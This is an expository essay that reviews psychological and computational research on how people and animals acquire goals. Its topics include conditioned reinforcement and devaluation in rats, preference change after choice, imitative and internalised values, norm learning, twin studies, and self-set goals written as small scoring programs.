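The bird rewarded only for eating kept expecting food where it had found some before, and got stuck. The best reward function gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing something not done recently as to eating.

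These results show that a reward for something other than fitness can raise fitness. They are weaker evidence about how human curiosity evolved, because the researchers chose the two features a reward function could use, and one of them measured how recently the bird had done something.

The account also explains why innate incentives cannot make up the whole reward function. Evolution can build in only incentives that are useful across the environments a species encounters. The simulated agents all cared about water, but each had to learn where its own water was. Money, exam grades and a boss's good opinion are useful to many people now, but they are too recent or too local for evolution to have made people value them for their own sake.

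### When a means becomes an end

Conditioned reinforcement is one way an animal could come to value such things. In the standard experiment, rats repeatedly see a light and then receive food. Later they find a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food, and they press it many times.

The rats may be pressing in the hope of food rather than because they want the light. Switching a coffee drinker to decaf shows whether she wants the taste or only the caffeine. Researchers use a similar test with rats, called a devaluation test, in which they make the original reward worthless to the animal and see whether it still works for what used to lead to that reward.

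Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested whether rats value a cue only as a route to the reward it predicts. As Rigoli describes the experiment, the rats first learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so that they no longer valued sugar water. Finally, the rats had access to a lever that produced only the cue. If they had valued the cue only as a route to sugar water, they should not have pressed the lever, but they did. This cannot have been an old habit, because the rats learned to press the lever only after the sugar water had lost its value.

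Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) likewise describes conditioned reinforcement as normally insensitive to devaluation. Findings are less consistent for sign-tracking, a related behaviour in which some rats approach and handle a lever that signals food, although touching it has no effect. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola, 2015) found that rats did this more after the sugar used as a reward had lost its value. But *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner* (Amaya, Stott and Smith, 2020) found that devaluation could reduce the behaviour, depending on the setting in which the food was devalued.

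A sceptic could accept Parkinson's result and still deny that the rats had a new end. Reinforcement learning distinguishes the reward function from the value function, which is the agent's running estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. Singh and colleagues place learned rewards in the value function. On this view, the rat's estimate for the cue was out of date. The rat had formed the estimate when it liked sugar water, and it had not seen the cue followed by sugar water since coming to dislike it.

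Rigoli replies that the objection is too strict. If a reward function can be learned, some learned values must be part of it, and these rats treated the cue as worth having when they decided what to do. This seems right as a description of how the rats chose. The sceptic's view fits better with what happens later, because animals stop working for a cue after encountering it often enough without the reward. Unlike curiosity, learned goals of this kind may therefore need occasional support from innate ones.

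### How value builds up and passes on

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is the most common formula for how a cue gains value. After each pairing, the value moves part of the way towards the reward that the animal has just received:

V(next) = V + α(R − V)

V is the cue's current value, R is the reward, and R − V is the prediction error. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error added to the value at each pairing. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward of 1, the first pairing raises the value from 0 to 0.20. The second raises it to 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.36, the third to 0.49, and the fifth to 0.67. The early pairings change the value most because the reward is most surprising then, which makes the prediction error largest.

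If the food then stops, R is 0 and the value shrinks by a fifth each time, to 0.22 after five presentations. Real animals do not unlearn so completely. A response that has disappeared in one experimental chamber often returns in another, and sometimes in the same one after a delay. Rigoli suggests that acquired incentives might also survive like this, but nobody has tested this systematically.

The rule also fails when the reward is itself learned. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light leads to food, and then hears a tone followed by the light, without food. Because the reward is now zero, the rule keeps the tone's value at zero, yet animals do start responding to the tone. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of conditioning, points out that temporal-difference learning can explain this, because it replaces the reward with the reward plus the value of whatever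 comes next. If the light's value has reached 0.67, the first pairing raises the tone's value to 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13. But each pairing also shows the animal the light without food, so the light loses value. With these figures and no discounting, the tone's value never rises above about 0.28.

That fits Pavlov's observation, quoted in *Higher-Order Conditioning*, that such second-order responses are "in most cases very weak". It also suggests that value doesn't pass easily down a long chain of cues.

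The tone's effect can be surprisingly independent of the food. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* describes an experiment by Holland and Rescorla in which devaluing the food reduced rats' responses to the first cue but not to the second. Rigoli interprets the first cue as partly a means and partly an end, and the second as purely an end. However, the rats only reacted to the cues and did not have to work for them. Rigoli acknowledges that no one has combined second-order cues, devaluation and a lever in one study.

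The order of learning matters. Sharpe and colleagues trained one group of rats in the usual order, in which a sound became a signal for sugar pellets and a second sound then became a signal for the first. Another group had the same pairings in reverse order, so the two sounds were paired before either was paired with food, a procedure called sensory preconditioning. Both groups went to the food port when they heard the second sound, so both had learned that it signalled food. But only the rats trained in the usual order would press a lever to hear it.

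The rats trained in reverse therefore knew that the sound led to food but did not want the sound. Sharpe and colleagues suggest tentatively that a cue gains value only if it occurs with something the animal already values at the time. In *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022) report that devaluing the food reduces food-port responses to a preconditioned cue, the kind these rats learned, but not to a second-order one. They add that the contrast between the two procedures is less clear when the two cues in a procedure are very similar or appear at the same moment.

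Rigoli suggests that this mechanism evolved as a shortcut. A brain of limited capacity cannot trace every consequence of every action, just as nobody can calculate a chess game to its end. It is far easier for an animal to seek whatever has usually led to food. Conditioned reinforcement would then let an animal acquire within its lifetime the kind of shortcut that the penalty for thirst provided through evolution over many generations.

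### From rats to people

This explanation of human ends relies heavily on studies of rats, including all the devaluation tests of conditioned reinforcement that Rigoli cites. People also respond to conditioned cues. In one gambling task, they avoided options that came with a cue previously paired with punishment. But without a devaluation step, such a result does not show whether they disliked the cue itself or still expected the punishment.

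Money is the usual example of something people learn to want for its own sake. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed that money motivates people so strongly because they have come to associate it with many kinds of reward, such as food, drink and comfort. Experiments have given this idea modest support at best. Rigoli proposes instead that money's power depends on the number of different situations in which it has brought rewards, though he admits that the evidence for this is circumstantial.

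The gap is widest for abstract ends, such as being generous or respecting tradition. Tradition can't be seen in the way a rat sees a light, so it is unclear what would have to occur alongside the reward. Rigoli offers a speculative answer. Someone might come to value attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents because other people approve. At some point they may work out what these have in common, conclude that they value tradition, and then pursue it in situations where nobody has ever rewarded them for it.

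If this is right, conditioning produces only individual wants, and people infer a more abstract goal by asking what single want would explain them. No experiment has yet tested this proposal. There is more research on a simpler case, in which people learn what they like from a single choice.

### Liking what one has chosen

In *Postdecision changes in the desirability of alternatives*, Brehm (1956) had women students rate household goods such as toasters, choose one of two as a gift, and then rate everything again. When the two items had similar initial ratings, the chosen one's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Psychologists repeated this free-choice experiment for half a century. Many explained the change by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people relieve by deciding that it was not so good.

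Chen and Risen (2010), in *How choice affects and reflects preferences*, argued that the design would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose someone's real liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a kettle, but they first rate both at 5. They will probably choose the toaster, which reveals a preference they already had but the first ratings missed. When they rate the items again, the ratings will on average be 6 and 4. The gap between the chosen and rejected items has grown from 0 to 2, although the person likes each item as much as before.

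Chen and Risen supported the argument with a group who gave both sets of ratings before making any choice. When they sorted these ratings by what people later chose, the gap between chosen and rejected options still grew, even though the choices came too late to cause the increase.

One way to correct for this is to measure the growth in such a group and subtract it from the growth in the ordinary one. Another is to ensure that the choice carries no information about preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do decisions shape preference?*, told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to read consciously, and asked them to choose one. In fact, no names appeared. People afterwards gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had chosen, but not to one a computer had chosen for them.

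The effect seems to be real, though smaller than the early studies suggested. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the problem and found an average shift of about 0.4 standard deviations.

Infants may also come to like something less after not choosing it. In *When not choosing leads to not liking* (Silver, Stahl and colleagues, 2020), infants of 10 to 20 months crawled to one of two equally attractive blocks. When they were then offered the rejected block and a new one, they tended to choose the new one. This tendency disappeared when the researchers had made the first choice for them.

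Chen and Risen's objection also applies here. Suppose an infant has slight preferences among a red, a blue and a green block, and picks red over blue. Three of the six possible rankings put red above blue, and two of those three also put green above blue. The infant should therefore pick green over blue two times out of three, even if its preferences never change. The condition in which the researchers chose does not rule this out, because their choice revealed nothing about what the infant liked. From seven experiments, Silver and colleagues concluded that neither existing preferences nor a liking for novelty explained the results. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) had already found a similar effect in young children and capuchin monkeys, using choices between objects they could not see.

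If infants and monkeys do change their preferences in this way, the explanation cannot depend on wanting to look consistent to other people or on having much of a self-image to protect.

### Oneself as the demonstrator

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, proposes that after acting, people work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them. The psychologist Daryl Bem had argued much earlier that people sometimes learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by observing what they do. Cushman adds an explanation of why this would be useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms rather than weighing up outcomes. These influences often contain good information. For example, an instinct may reflect dangers that killed people's ancestors, and a habit may reflect years of trial and error. But a person cannot use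 that information in planning until it takes the form of a belief or a desire. Cushman calls this rationalisation a useful fiction because the desire did not cause the original action but can improve later ones.

This is close to IRL with oneself as the demonstrator, a comparison Cushman draws himself. Suppose the walker has taken the long, dry path for years out of habit, then asks himself why. If he treats his walks as fairly deliberate choices, he should conclude, as an outside observer would, that he probably dislikes mud. He can then plan a dry route in a new park, which he could not have done from habit alone.

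He can also make an outside observer's mistakes. The people in the holiday experiment had in effect chosen at random (β = 0), so they should have learned nothing about their tastes, but they apparently treated a random button press as a real decision. When a computer chose, they correctly drew no conclusion. In other experiments, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed some of them the face they had rejected. Many did not notice, and later tended to prefer the face they wrongly believed they had chosen.

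People can make an inference about their own reward function true by adopting it, which they can't do with an inference about someone else's. An observer who concludes that the absent-minded walker hates mud is wrong, however confident they become. If the walker concludes the same about himself and adopts that preference, he does then dislike mud. The demonstration does not have to be expert, or even deliberate, because there may be no earlier preference for the inference to get wrong.

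It is unclear how far Cushman's account extends beyond such cases. The free-choice experiments mostly involve options that people already liked about equally, and they measure modest shifts in how much people like them. An owner may also rate a toaster higher only because they now think it makes better toast, which would be a new belief about a means. The experiments have no equivalent of the devaluation test to rule this out.

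## Do people take over wants from other people?

People often want the same things as those around them. The children of football supporters tend to support the same club, although they have never got food or comfort from it. If they came to care about the club by watching their parents care about it, they learned a goal from demonstrations. This would be the strongest challenge to the premise that people learn goals without expert demonstrations. The premise would then hold only if the people they watch don't count as experts.

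In what Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning, a person infers what someone else is pursuing and then comes to value it as an end of their own. The toddlers who offered an adult broccoli had only inferred the adult's goal. Rigoli speculates that the process evolved because people who want the same things have a reason to work together.

### How to recognise a borrowed want

Suppose a boy watches a girl collect bottle tops and later starts collecting them himself. He may have adopted her goal, or he may just be copying her movements, with no interest in what he picks up. He may already have wanted bottle tops and learned from her how to get them, such as where to look. Or he may have collected them for years in the past, and seeing her do it prompted him to start again. Psychologists call this last case goal contagion, in which seeing someone pursue a goal activates the same goal in an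 observer who already has it.

He might also want her company and collect bottle tops to make friends with her. If he saw her swap them for sweets, the bottle tops may have become attractive to him through conditioned reinforcement.

Rigoli outlines an experiment that would exclude most of these explanations. A model presses a lever to make a visual cue appear, while an observer with no interest in the cue watches. The observer later gets a chain that produces the same cue. If the observer pulls it, they cannot be copying a movement, because the model never pulled a chain. If the cue also leads to nothing else and nobody is there to impress, the most likely explanation is that the observer now wants the cue. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions.

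### Imitation and goal contagion

*Transmission of aggression through imitation of aggressive models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961) reports an experiment with 72 nursery-school children. A third watched an adult attack an inflatable doll, a third watched an adult play quietly, and a third watched nobody. No one rewarded or punished the adult. When the children later had a doll to play with, those who had seen the attack were more likely to attack it.

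Rigoli suggests that the children may have inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll, and adopted that end. He thinks automatic copying poorly explains imitation that adapts to the model's goal, and that a wish to bond with the model poorly explains imitation after the model has left. But Bandura's children reproduced many details they didn't need if they only wanted to damage the doll, such as hitting it with a mallet and repeating the adult's phrases. An experimenter also sat in a corner doing paperwork, because some children would not stay in the room alone. The experiment therefore shows that children imitate without a reward, but not that they had acquired a new end.

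Children also imitate a person more when they see that person rewarded, but they may have learned only that the action earns a reward. In a more relevant experiment by Arenson (1976), some of the 36 preschool children watched others receive a reward after a light came on. The observers later worked to turn on the light without any reward. As Rigoli points out, nobody has repeated this with a devalued reward, so the children may have wanted the light only for the reward that had followed it.

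Research on goal contagion provides less evidence that people take over wants from others than its name suggests. In an experiment by Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004), people read about someone trying to earn money and then had a chance to pursue money themselves. Those who already cared about money pursued it more after reading this than after reading about something else. Those who did not care about money showed no such effect, even though imitative incentive learning should have produced a new want in them.

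It is uncertain whether people take over goals from watching others. Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues (2021), in *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?*, combined 48 results from 4,751 participants and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results, they estimated an effect of 0.15 and could no longer rule out zero.

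### Borrowed patience

Preferences can shift towards those of another person even when nobody is trying to influence them. Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, asked 27 people to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. From these choices they estimated each person's discount rate, k, using a standard formula:

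value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

£20 in 50 days is worth £10 today to someone with a k of 0.02 per day, and about £13 to someone more patient, with a k of 0.01.

The participants then made the same kind of choice for a partner, and after each one they learned what the partner would have chosen. The partner was in fact a computer simulation with a discount rate well above or below their own. Finally, they chose for themselves again. Garvert and colleagues measured how far they had moved towards the partner, using logarithms of the discount rates:

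shift = (own rate after − own rate before) / (partner's rate − own rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means full adoption of the partner's rate. The average shift among the 22 people who remained after exclusions was reliably above 0 (p = 0.006).

Rigoli objects that the feedback may have worked as approval. Participants who learned that the patient option was "correct" may have kept choosing it because of conditioned reinforcement. Garvert and colleagues had run a control experiment that partly answers this objection. Participants made the same responses and received feedback, but each offer appeared as a dot on a graph, and they had to learn which side of an invisible line it fell on. Their own discount rates did not shift significantly (p = 0.55). Approval for particular responses therefore does not seem enough to explain the original result, though approval for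 judging a person correctly might have a different effect.

The shift also occurred when participants knew that they were choosing for a computer, which makes it harder to interpret as the adoption of someone else's ends. Garvert and colleagues suggest that the brain uses some of the same circuitry to calculate value for oneself and for others, so that learning another's preferences alters one's own without any decision to change. They found supporting evidence in brain scans of 27 further participants. Each had learned about one partner before the scan and learned about another during it. One partner had a higher discount rate than the participant's original rate, and the other had a lower one. The participants' preferences moved towards the first partner and then towards the second. A preference that changes direction so readily is unlikely to be a lasting end. The participants also wanted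 money throughout, and the partners influenced how long they would wait for it.

In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020), participants repeatedly chose between two symbols that paid out money with different probabilities. They sometimes watched another person choose between the same symbols, without seeing the result. In three experiments, with 24, 44 and 302 participants, the best model of participants' choices was one in which each choice by the other person acted as a small extra reward for the chosen symbol. This model did better than one in which participants used IRL to infer how the other person valued the symbols.

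Participants may have been learning which symbols paid well, rather than taking over a want directly from another person. As Rigoli notes, the symbols always led to money, so seeing someone choose a symbol was also evidence that it paid well. Najar and colleagues also found that participants imitated skilled demonstrators and largely ignored unskilled ones, which favours this interpretation. Skill should matter much more to someone looking for the best route to money than to someone picking up a liking for a symbol.

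### Plastic discs

Rigoli considers a set of experiments with young children the most compelling evidence for imitative incentive learning. In *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation* (Greer and Singer-Dudek, 2008), six children aged 3 to 5 did simple tasks and received either a favourite food or a small plastic disc (a piece of string for one child) for each correct response. The food kept them working, but the discs and string neither kept them working nor helped them learn anything new.

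Each child then did a different task beside another child. A partition hid the other child's work, but the participant could see the other child receiving discs. The participant received none, however well they did. When the original tests resumed, the discs improved all six children's performance on familiar tasks and their learning of new ones.

The discs never led to food or money, so the children had no obvious reason to see them as a means to something else. Rigoli adds that the observers performed no action while watching, which would rule out conditioned reinforcement. Greer and Singer-Dudek's own description contradicts him, because the observers were working too and got nothing while they watched another child receive discs for working. The observers may have come to want discs because of the unfairness, or because discs had become a sign of doing well.

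Being denied items does not seem to be enough to make children want them. In *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, three preschoolers worked next to an empty chair while strings or toothpicks were put into a cup in front of it. The children still did not want the items. When another child sat in the chair, all three came to want them. The empty chair always came first, though, so by then the children had also had more experience of going without the items. Singer-Dudek and Chang likewise report that the procedure changed the value of neutral items only when another child served as the model.

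The effect also does not seem to depend on pleasing an adult. In a follow-up by the same research group with three 4-year-olds, metal washers dropped into the other child's cup through a chute, with no experimenter present. The washers became rewarding and were still rewarding 6 to 10 weeks later.

These results are good evidence that children can come to want something because another child has it, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. The samples are tiny, and Greer and Singer-Dudek continued the observation sessions until each child repeatedly asked for the discs or tried to take them, so they stopped only when the procedure seemed to have worked. It is also unclear whether the observers inferred anybody's goal. They saw another child being given discs, not trying to get them, and may have wanted discs out of envy without considering what the other child wanted.

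### Norms from very few examples

Much of what children take over from other people consists of norms, or rules about what people ought to do. Adults state many of these outright, but children also infer them from behaviour. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, had an adult show 3-year-olds an unfamiliar action without saying it was the right way to do anything. The children treated the action as a norm if the adult performed it as though it were familiar, but not if the adult seemed to be making it up.

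In *Young children see a single action and infer a social norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found that many 3-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing an adult do something just once, even when nothing in the adult's words or manner suggested a rule. The children objected when someone else acted differently. This is important evidence that they had inferred a norm, because a child who was only copying the adult would have no reason to correct anybody else.

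One action is consistent with a norm, a personal preference or a passing whim. The children assumed a norm, much as infants who watch someone reach assume that the person is after the object rather than the place. This inductive bias lets children generalise from one person's action to everyone, but it must often mislead them, since much of what adults do follows no rule. Children who object to a violation also may not value the norm for itself. They may enjoy being right, or expect an adult to approve.

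Learners also have to work out how far a rule extends. Suppose a nursery worker tells off three children for putting toys on a high shelf. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, or it might also forbid leaving them there when someone else has done it. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, propose that people decide between such rules by what statisticians call the size principle:

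P(n examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)ⁿ

If the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of case and the broad one covers 20, each telling-off for putting a toy on the shelf is twice as likely under the narrow rule. Starting from even odds, three tellings-off make the narrow rule 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely as the broad one, which gives it a probability of about 0.89. In Nichols and colleagues' experiments, adults who learned unfamiliar rules from a few sample violations followed this pattern. When every example showed someone doing something, they tended to conclude that the rule did not cover allowing it to happen.

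The calculation assumes that the examples are a fair sample of violations. If the nursery worker also minds toys being left on the shelf but never notices who left them, the children will become confident in a rule that is too narrow. The calculation also starts with only two candidate rules, so three examples are enough to favour one strongly. It explains how people learn what a rule is, but doesn't explain why they care about keeping it.

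### Keeping the caregiver's approval

Caring about a rule when nobody is watching is a problem for any account based on approval. A child who tidies up only for praise should stop when the praise stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that children learn to predict their caregiver's approval and then use the prediction to reward themselves. Their learner maximises:

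total reward = reward from the environment + caregiver's reward if present, or predicted reward if absent

In a simulation that tested this idea, an agent moved around a 5 by 5 grid with three obstacles and received a reward of 0.4 from a caregiver whenever it reached a green square. Each step forward reduced its total reward by 0.045. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learner then stopped going to the green square, because moving now only reduced its reward. A second agent had trained a neural network to predict the caregiver's rewards from its situation and action. It used these predictions as its reward and performed as well as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

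To test generalisation, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then tested them on grids with five. An agent that practised on the new grids using only its predicted reward did better than one that kept its old policy unchanged (p < 0.05). It did not do significantly worse than one that still received the caregiver's real reward (p = 0.32), though ten runs of each may be too few to detect a modest difference. Part of the advantage over the unchanged policy came from 6,000 extra episodes of practice, but the agent could benefit from them only because it had a reward to learn from. A green square marked the goal in all the new grids, which made them easier.

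The agent could also internalise a reward for helping. In another set of grids, a second agent could reach the green square only if the first agent moved a boulder out of the way, and the caregiver rewarded the first agent when the second reached the square. The first agent continued to move boulders after the caregiver had left.

The result was different when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on only a twelfth of the data from the agent's time with the caregiver. After the caregiver left, the agent's predicted reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell, because it went round in loops that exploited mistakes in the network's predictions. The agent was exploiting its own inaccurate memory of approval, unlike the girl who tipped out the rubbish to earn more praise, which was real.

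The simulations show that the mechanism could work, but not that children have it. The values last because the network learns only from the caregiver's rewards, so nothing can weaken its predictions once the caregiver has gone. But animals eventually stop working for a cue that no longer leads to a reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that their agent cannot tell means from ends. If the caregiver had rewarded the agent when it moved the boulder, which might be a more natural time to praise a helper, it would have learned to value moving boulders.

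### What twins reveal about values

Children resemble their parents partly because they learn from them and partly because they share their genes. Studies of football families or religious families cannot separate the two, but twin studies can, at least roughly. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half of the genes that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike in some value, researchers attribute the difference to genes. The simplest calculation uses the correlation between twins of each kind:

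heritability = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

shared environment = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

For example, correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 give a heritability of 0.4 and a shared-environment effect of 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

*Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined results for 17,804 traits from over 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 49%, and shared environment accounted for about 17% of the variation. These averages include physical traits such as height, but values are also partly heritable. Researchers typically estimate the heritability of political ideology at around 40%, and they have also found genetic influences on religiousness and moral attitudes.

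Such results limit how much of the difference between people can come from adopting their parents' wants. If children simply adopted the ends they saw at home, fraternal twins would be almost as similar as identical ones. However, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, found no genetic influence on political attitudes in childhood and adolescence, when the family environment mattered a great deal. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties, among people who had left their parents' home. This fits poorly with a simple version of value internalisation, in which a caregiver's values should persist after the learner leaves.

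Heritability does not limit social learning in general. It measures how much of the difference between people in a population is due to genes, so it does not reflect values that everyone in a society learns from each other. Twin studies count wants that only one twin picks up from a friend as unshared experience. Genes can also work through social learning, as when a naturally sociable teenager seeks out a particular crowd and adopts its wants. Twin studies may also overstate the role of genes if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones.

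### Are the people we learn from experts?

Few of the models that participants observed in these studies had to be nearly optimal, as experts in IRL are. Hitting a doll takes no skill. Garvert and colleagues deliberately made their simulated partners' choices noisy, and no level of patience counts as expert anyway. In the disc experiments, the observers could not see what the other child was doing, so they saw something closer to a list of that child's rewards than to a demonstration of how to get them.

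A caregiver who gives approval is judging the learner's own attempts rather than demonstrating anything. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suppose that caregivers pass on goals that a culture has refined over generations, which might make them experts on what is worth wanting. IRL assumes a different kind of expertise, which is skill at achieving a goal. A burglar can have that skill while pursuing a goal that nobody should adopt, and someone who cooks badly can still teach a child to value good food.

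People do consider competence when it is useful to them. Participants in Najar and colleagues' experiments copied only skilled choosers. *Bigger knows better* (Rakoczy, Hamann and colleagues, 2010) found that preschoolers preferred to learn the rules of a game from an adult rather than another child, and treated the adult's way as the correct one. But these participants were learning which option was more rewarding or how a game worked. The models for the children who came to want plastic discs were other preschoolers, whose only visible achievement was being given some.

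## How do people set goals of their own and reward themselves for reaching them?

People can also set goals without copying anyone, unlike the children who came to want plastic discs after seeing another child get them. A man might try to cross a car park without stepping on a white line, even though he gets no food, money or praise for managing it. He may still be pleased if he succeeds and annoyed if he fails. The outcome meant nothing to him a minute ago, but it now works as a reward because he has decided that it counts.

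### A meaningless picture as a reward

*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) reports six experiments on this ability. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six images. In some blocks of trials, a correct response earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract pictures, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and pressing the correct key made the goal picture appear.

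In one experiment the goal picture changed on every trial, so it could not gain value through repeated pairings, as a light does when it repeatedly comes before food. Participants still learned from it, though less efficiently than from points. This result closely replicated a 2022 study by McDougle and others. That study also found that such goals contribute to the brain signals involved in learning values.

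In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the reward R came from the food. Here people produce R themselves by comparing what they see with the goal, and then learn from the prediction error in the usual way. Perhaps participants wanted to do well, and the picture only showed them that they had pressed the right key. The same could be true of the points, though, since participants received course credit just for taking part.

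### Success as part of the reward

Reaching a goal also seems to change how rewarding people find outcomes that already have some value, as Molinaro and Collins argued in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023). In their example, someone goes to an ice-cream cart that normally sells vanilla and chocolate, and orders chocolate, their favourite of the two. They then notice that the cart now has pistachio, which they like even more. The chocolate is the same as ever, but they are less happy with it. If their goal was to get the best ice cream available, they have failed. The proposed formula is:

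total reward = ω × (1 if the goal is reached, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × value of the outcome

The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much success matters compared with the outcome itself. If chocolate is worth 0.6 and ω is 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 before the customer notices the pistachio and only 0.3 afterwards.

Bavard and colleagues proposed a different explanation, range adaptation, in which people rescale each outcome between the worst and the best available. If vanilla is worth 0.3 and pistachio 0.9, the chocolate falls from 1 to 0.5. Both theories predict the disappointment, and only detailed data on people's choices can tell them apart.

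One of the data sets came from 800 people who had learned about pairs of symbols. In one pair, both symbols could give 10 points, but the worse one did so only a quarter of the time. In another pair, the better symbol gave 1 point three-quarters of the time. When participants later chose between these two symbols, they picked the 10-point one only 42% of the time, although it gave 2.5 points on average and the other gave 0.75. They seemed to have learned which symbol had been the successful choice in its own pair. The goal-based model best described about 34% of the participants and range adaptation 19%, while other models, some of them simpler, best described the rest. The goal-based model also did better than range adaptation in a new preregistered experiment and its replication.

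Molinaro and Collins had to assume that every participant's goal was to find the best option available. Their results are good evidence that success adds something to a reward, but the task more or less imposed the goal.

### Turning a list of goals into a rule

Using a picture as a reward takes effort. Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold the goal in working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and compare each outcome with it. This leaves less capacity for learning which key to press. If the goals stay the same and have something in common, people can replace them with a short rule, such as "purple pictures are good", and move the rule to long-term memory, a process called reward function compression.

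The first experiment varied the number of goal pictures in a block from one to four. Each trial involved only one of them, and its label appeared at the start, so participants did not need to remember the others. The 54 participants still learned less well as the number of goals grew. They recognised the goal pictures just as well, which suggests that the extra goals interfered with learning the keys.

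More goals also meant that participants saw each one less often, so the second experiment kept the number and frequency constant. Its 51 participants saw eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in, and four of the eight were goals. In some blocks, a single feature identified the goals, such as being filled in. In others, no simple rule covered the goals, which might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Participants learned the keys better when a simple rule existed (p = 0.002), by an estimated 3 to 13 percentage points. They also recognised the goals better in those blocks, which could have helped them learn because people who misread the feedback learn the wrong key. But the advantage remained after Molinaro and Collins allowed for recognition errors.

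The remaining experiments support the same account. Showing the goal pictures more often did not help when there were too many to keep in mind. Participants learned less well when a picture was a goal on one trial and a non-goal on another. When the goal pictures stayed the same throughout, participants eventually learned about as efficiently as they did with points, and they came to like the goal pictures more than the others. This liking could be the start of an acquired end, but nobody checked whether it outlasted the task.

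The evidence for compression is indirect. Participants who recognised a goal faster also learned better, but better learning may have caused the faster recognition. Molinaro and Collins did not model how people find the rule, and they leave open what happens when people meet new outcomes. Unlike someone who has memorised four figures, someone who has reduced the goals to "filled figures" could judge a filled hexagon immediately, but would misjudge it if the rule were wrong.

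### Goals as small programs

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the goals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to invent their own. Online participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom containing balls, blocks and other objects, then described a single-player game and how to score it. They could play their game and revise it. Excluding unclear or unsuitable entries left 98 games.

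One proposal is that a goal people set for themselves is a small program that takes a record of what someone did and outputs a score. The record matters because a reward function that depends only on the final state cannot express many ordinary goals. A ball in a bin is in the same state whether someone threw it there or walked over and put it in.

Each program has a section of preferences, which define what the player should do, and a scoring section. It may also include instructions for setting up the room and a condition that ends the game. A game of throwing a ball into a bin looks like this in simplified notation:

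```
preference ball-in-bin:
  then
    once (agent_holds ball)
    hold (not (agent_holds ball)) and (in_motion ball)
    once (not (in_motion ball)) and (in bin ball)

scoring:
  count ball-in-bin
```

The expressions in brackets are predicates, which are true or false at any moment. "Once" requires its condition to be true at a single moment, "hold" requires it to stay true for a stretch of time, and "then" puts the three stages in order. The player must hold the ball, the ball must travel without the player touching it, and it must come to rest in the bin. A player who makes five throws and succeeds on three scores 3.

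The program still has a loophole, because a player who leans over the bin and drops the ball in also scores. Most people would call that cheating. Requiring the player to be standing on a rug at the start closes the loophole, as long as the rug is some way from the bin. The same parts then make a new goal, which is to throw a block from the rug on to a desk:

```
preference block-on-desk:
  then
    once (agent_holds block) and (on rug agent)
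    hold (not (agent_holds block)) and (in_motion block)
    once (not (in_motion block)) and (on desk block)

scoring:
  (count ball-in-bin) + 3 × (count block-on-desk)
```

Three balls in the bin and one block on the desk now score 3 + 3 = 6. The second preference has the same structure as the first, with a different object, a different target and one extra condition. A player could combine ten parts (three objects to throw, three places to stand and four targets) into 36 throwing goals.

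The participants' games showed this kind of reuse. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures after ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, and half appeared only once. People also matched actions to objects in ways that made physical sense. They usually threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

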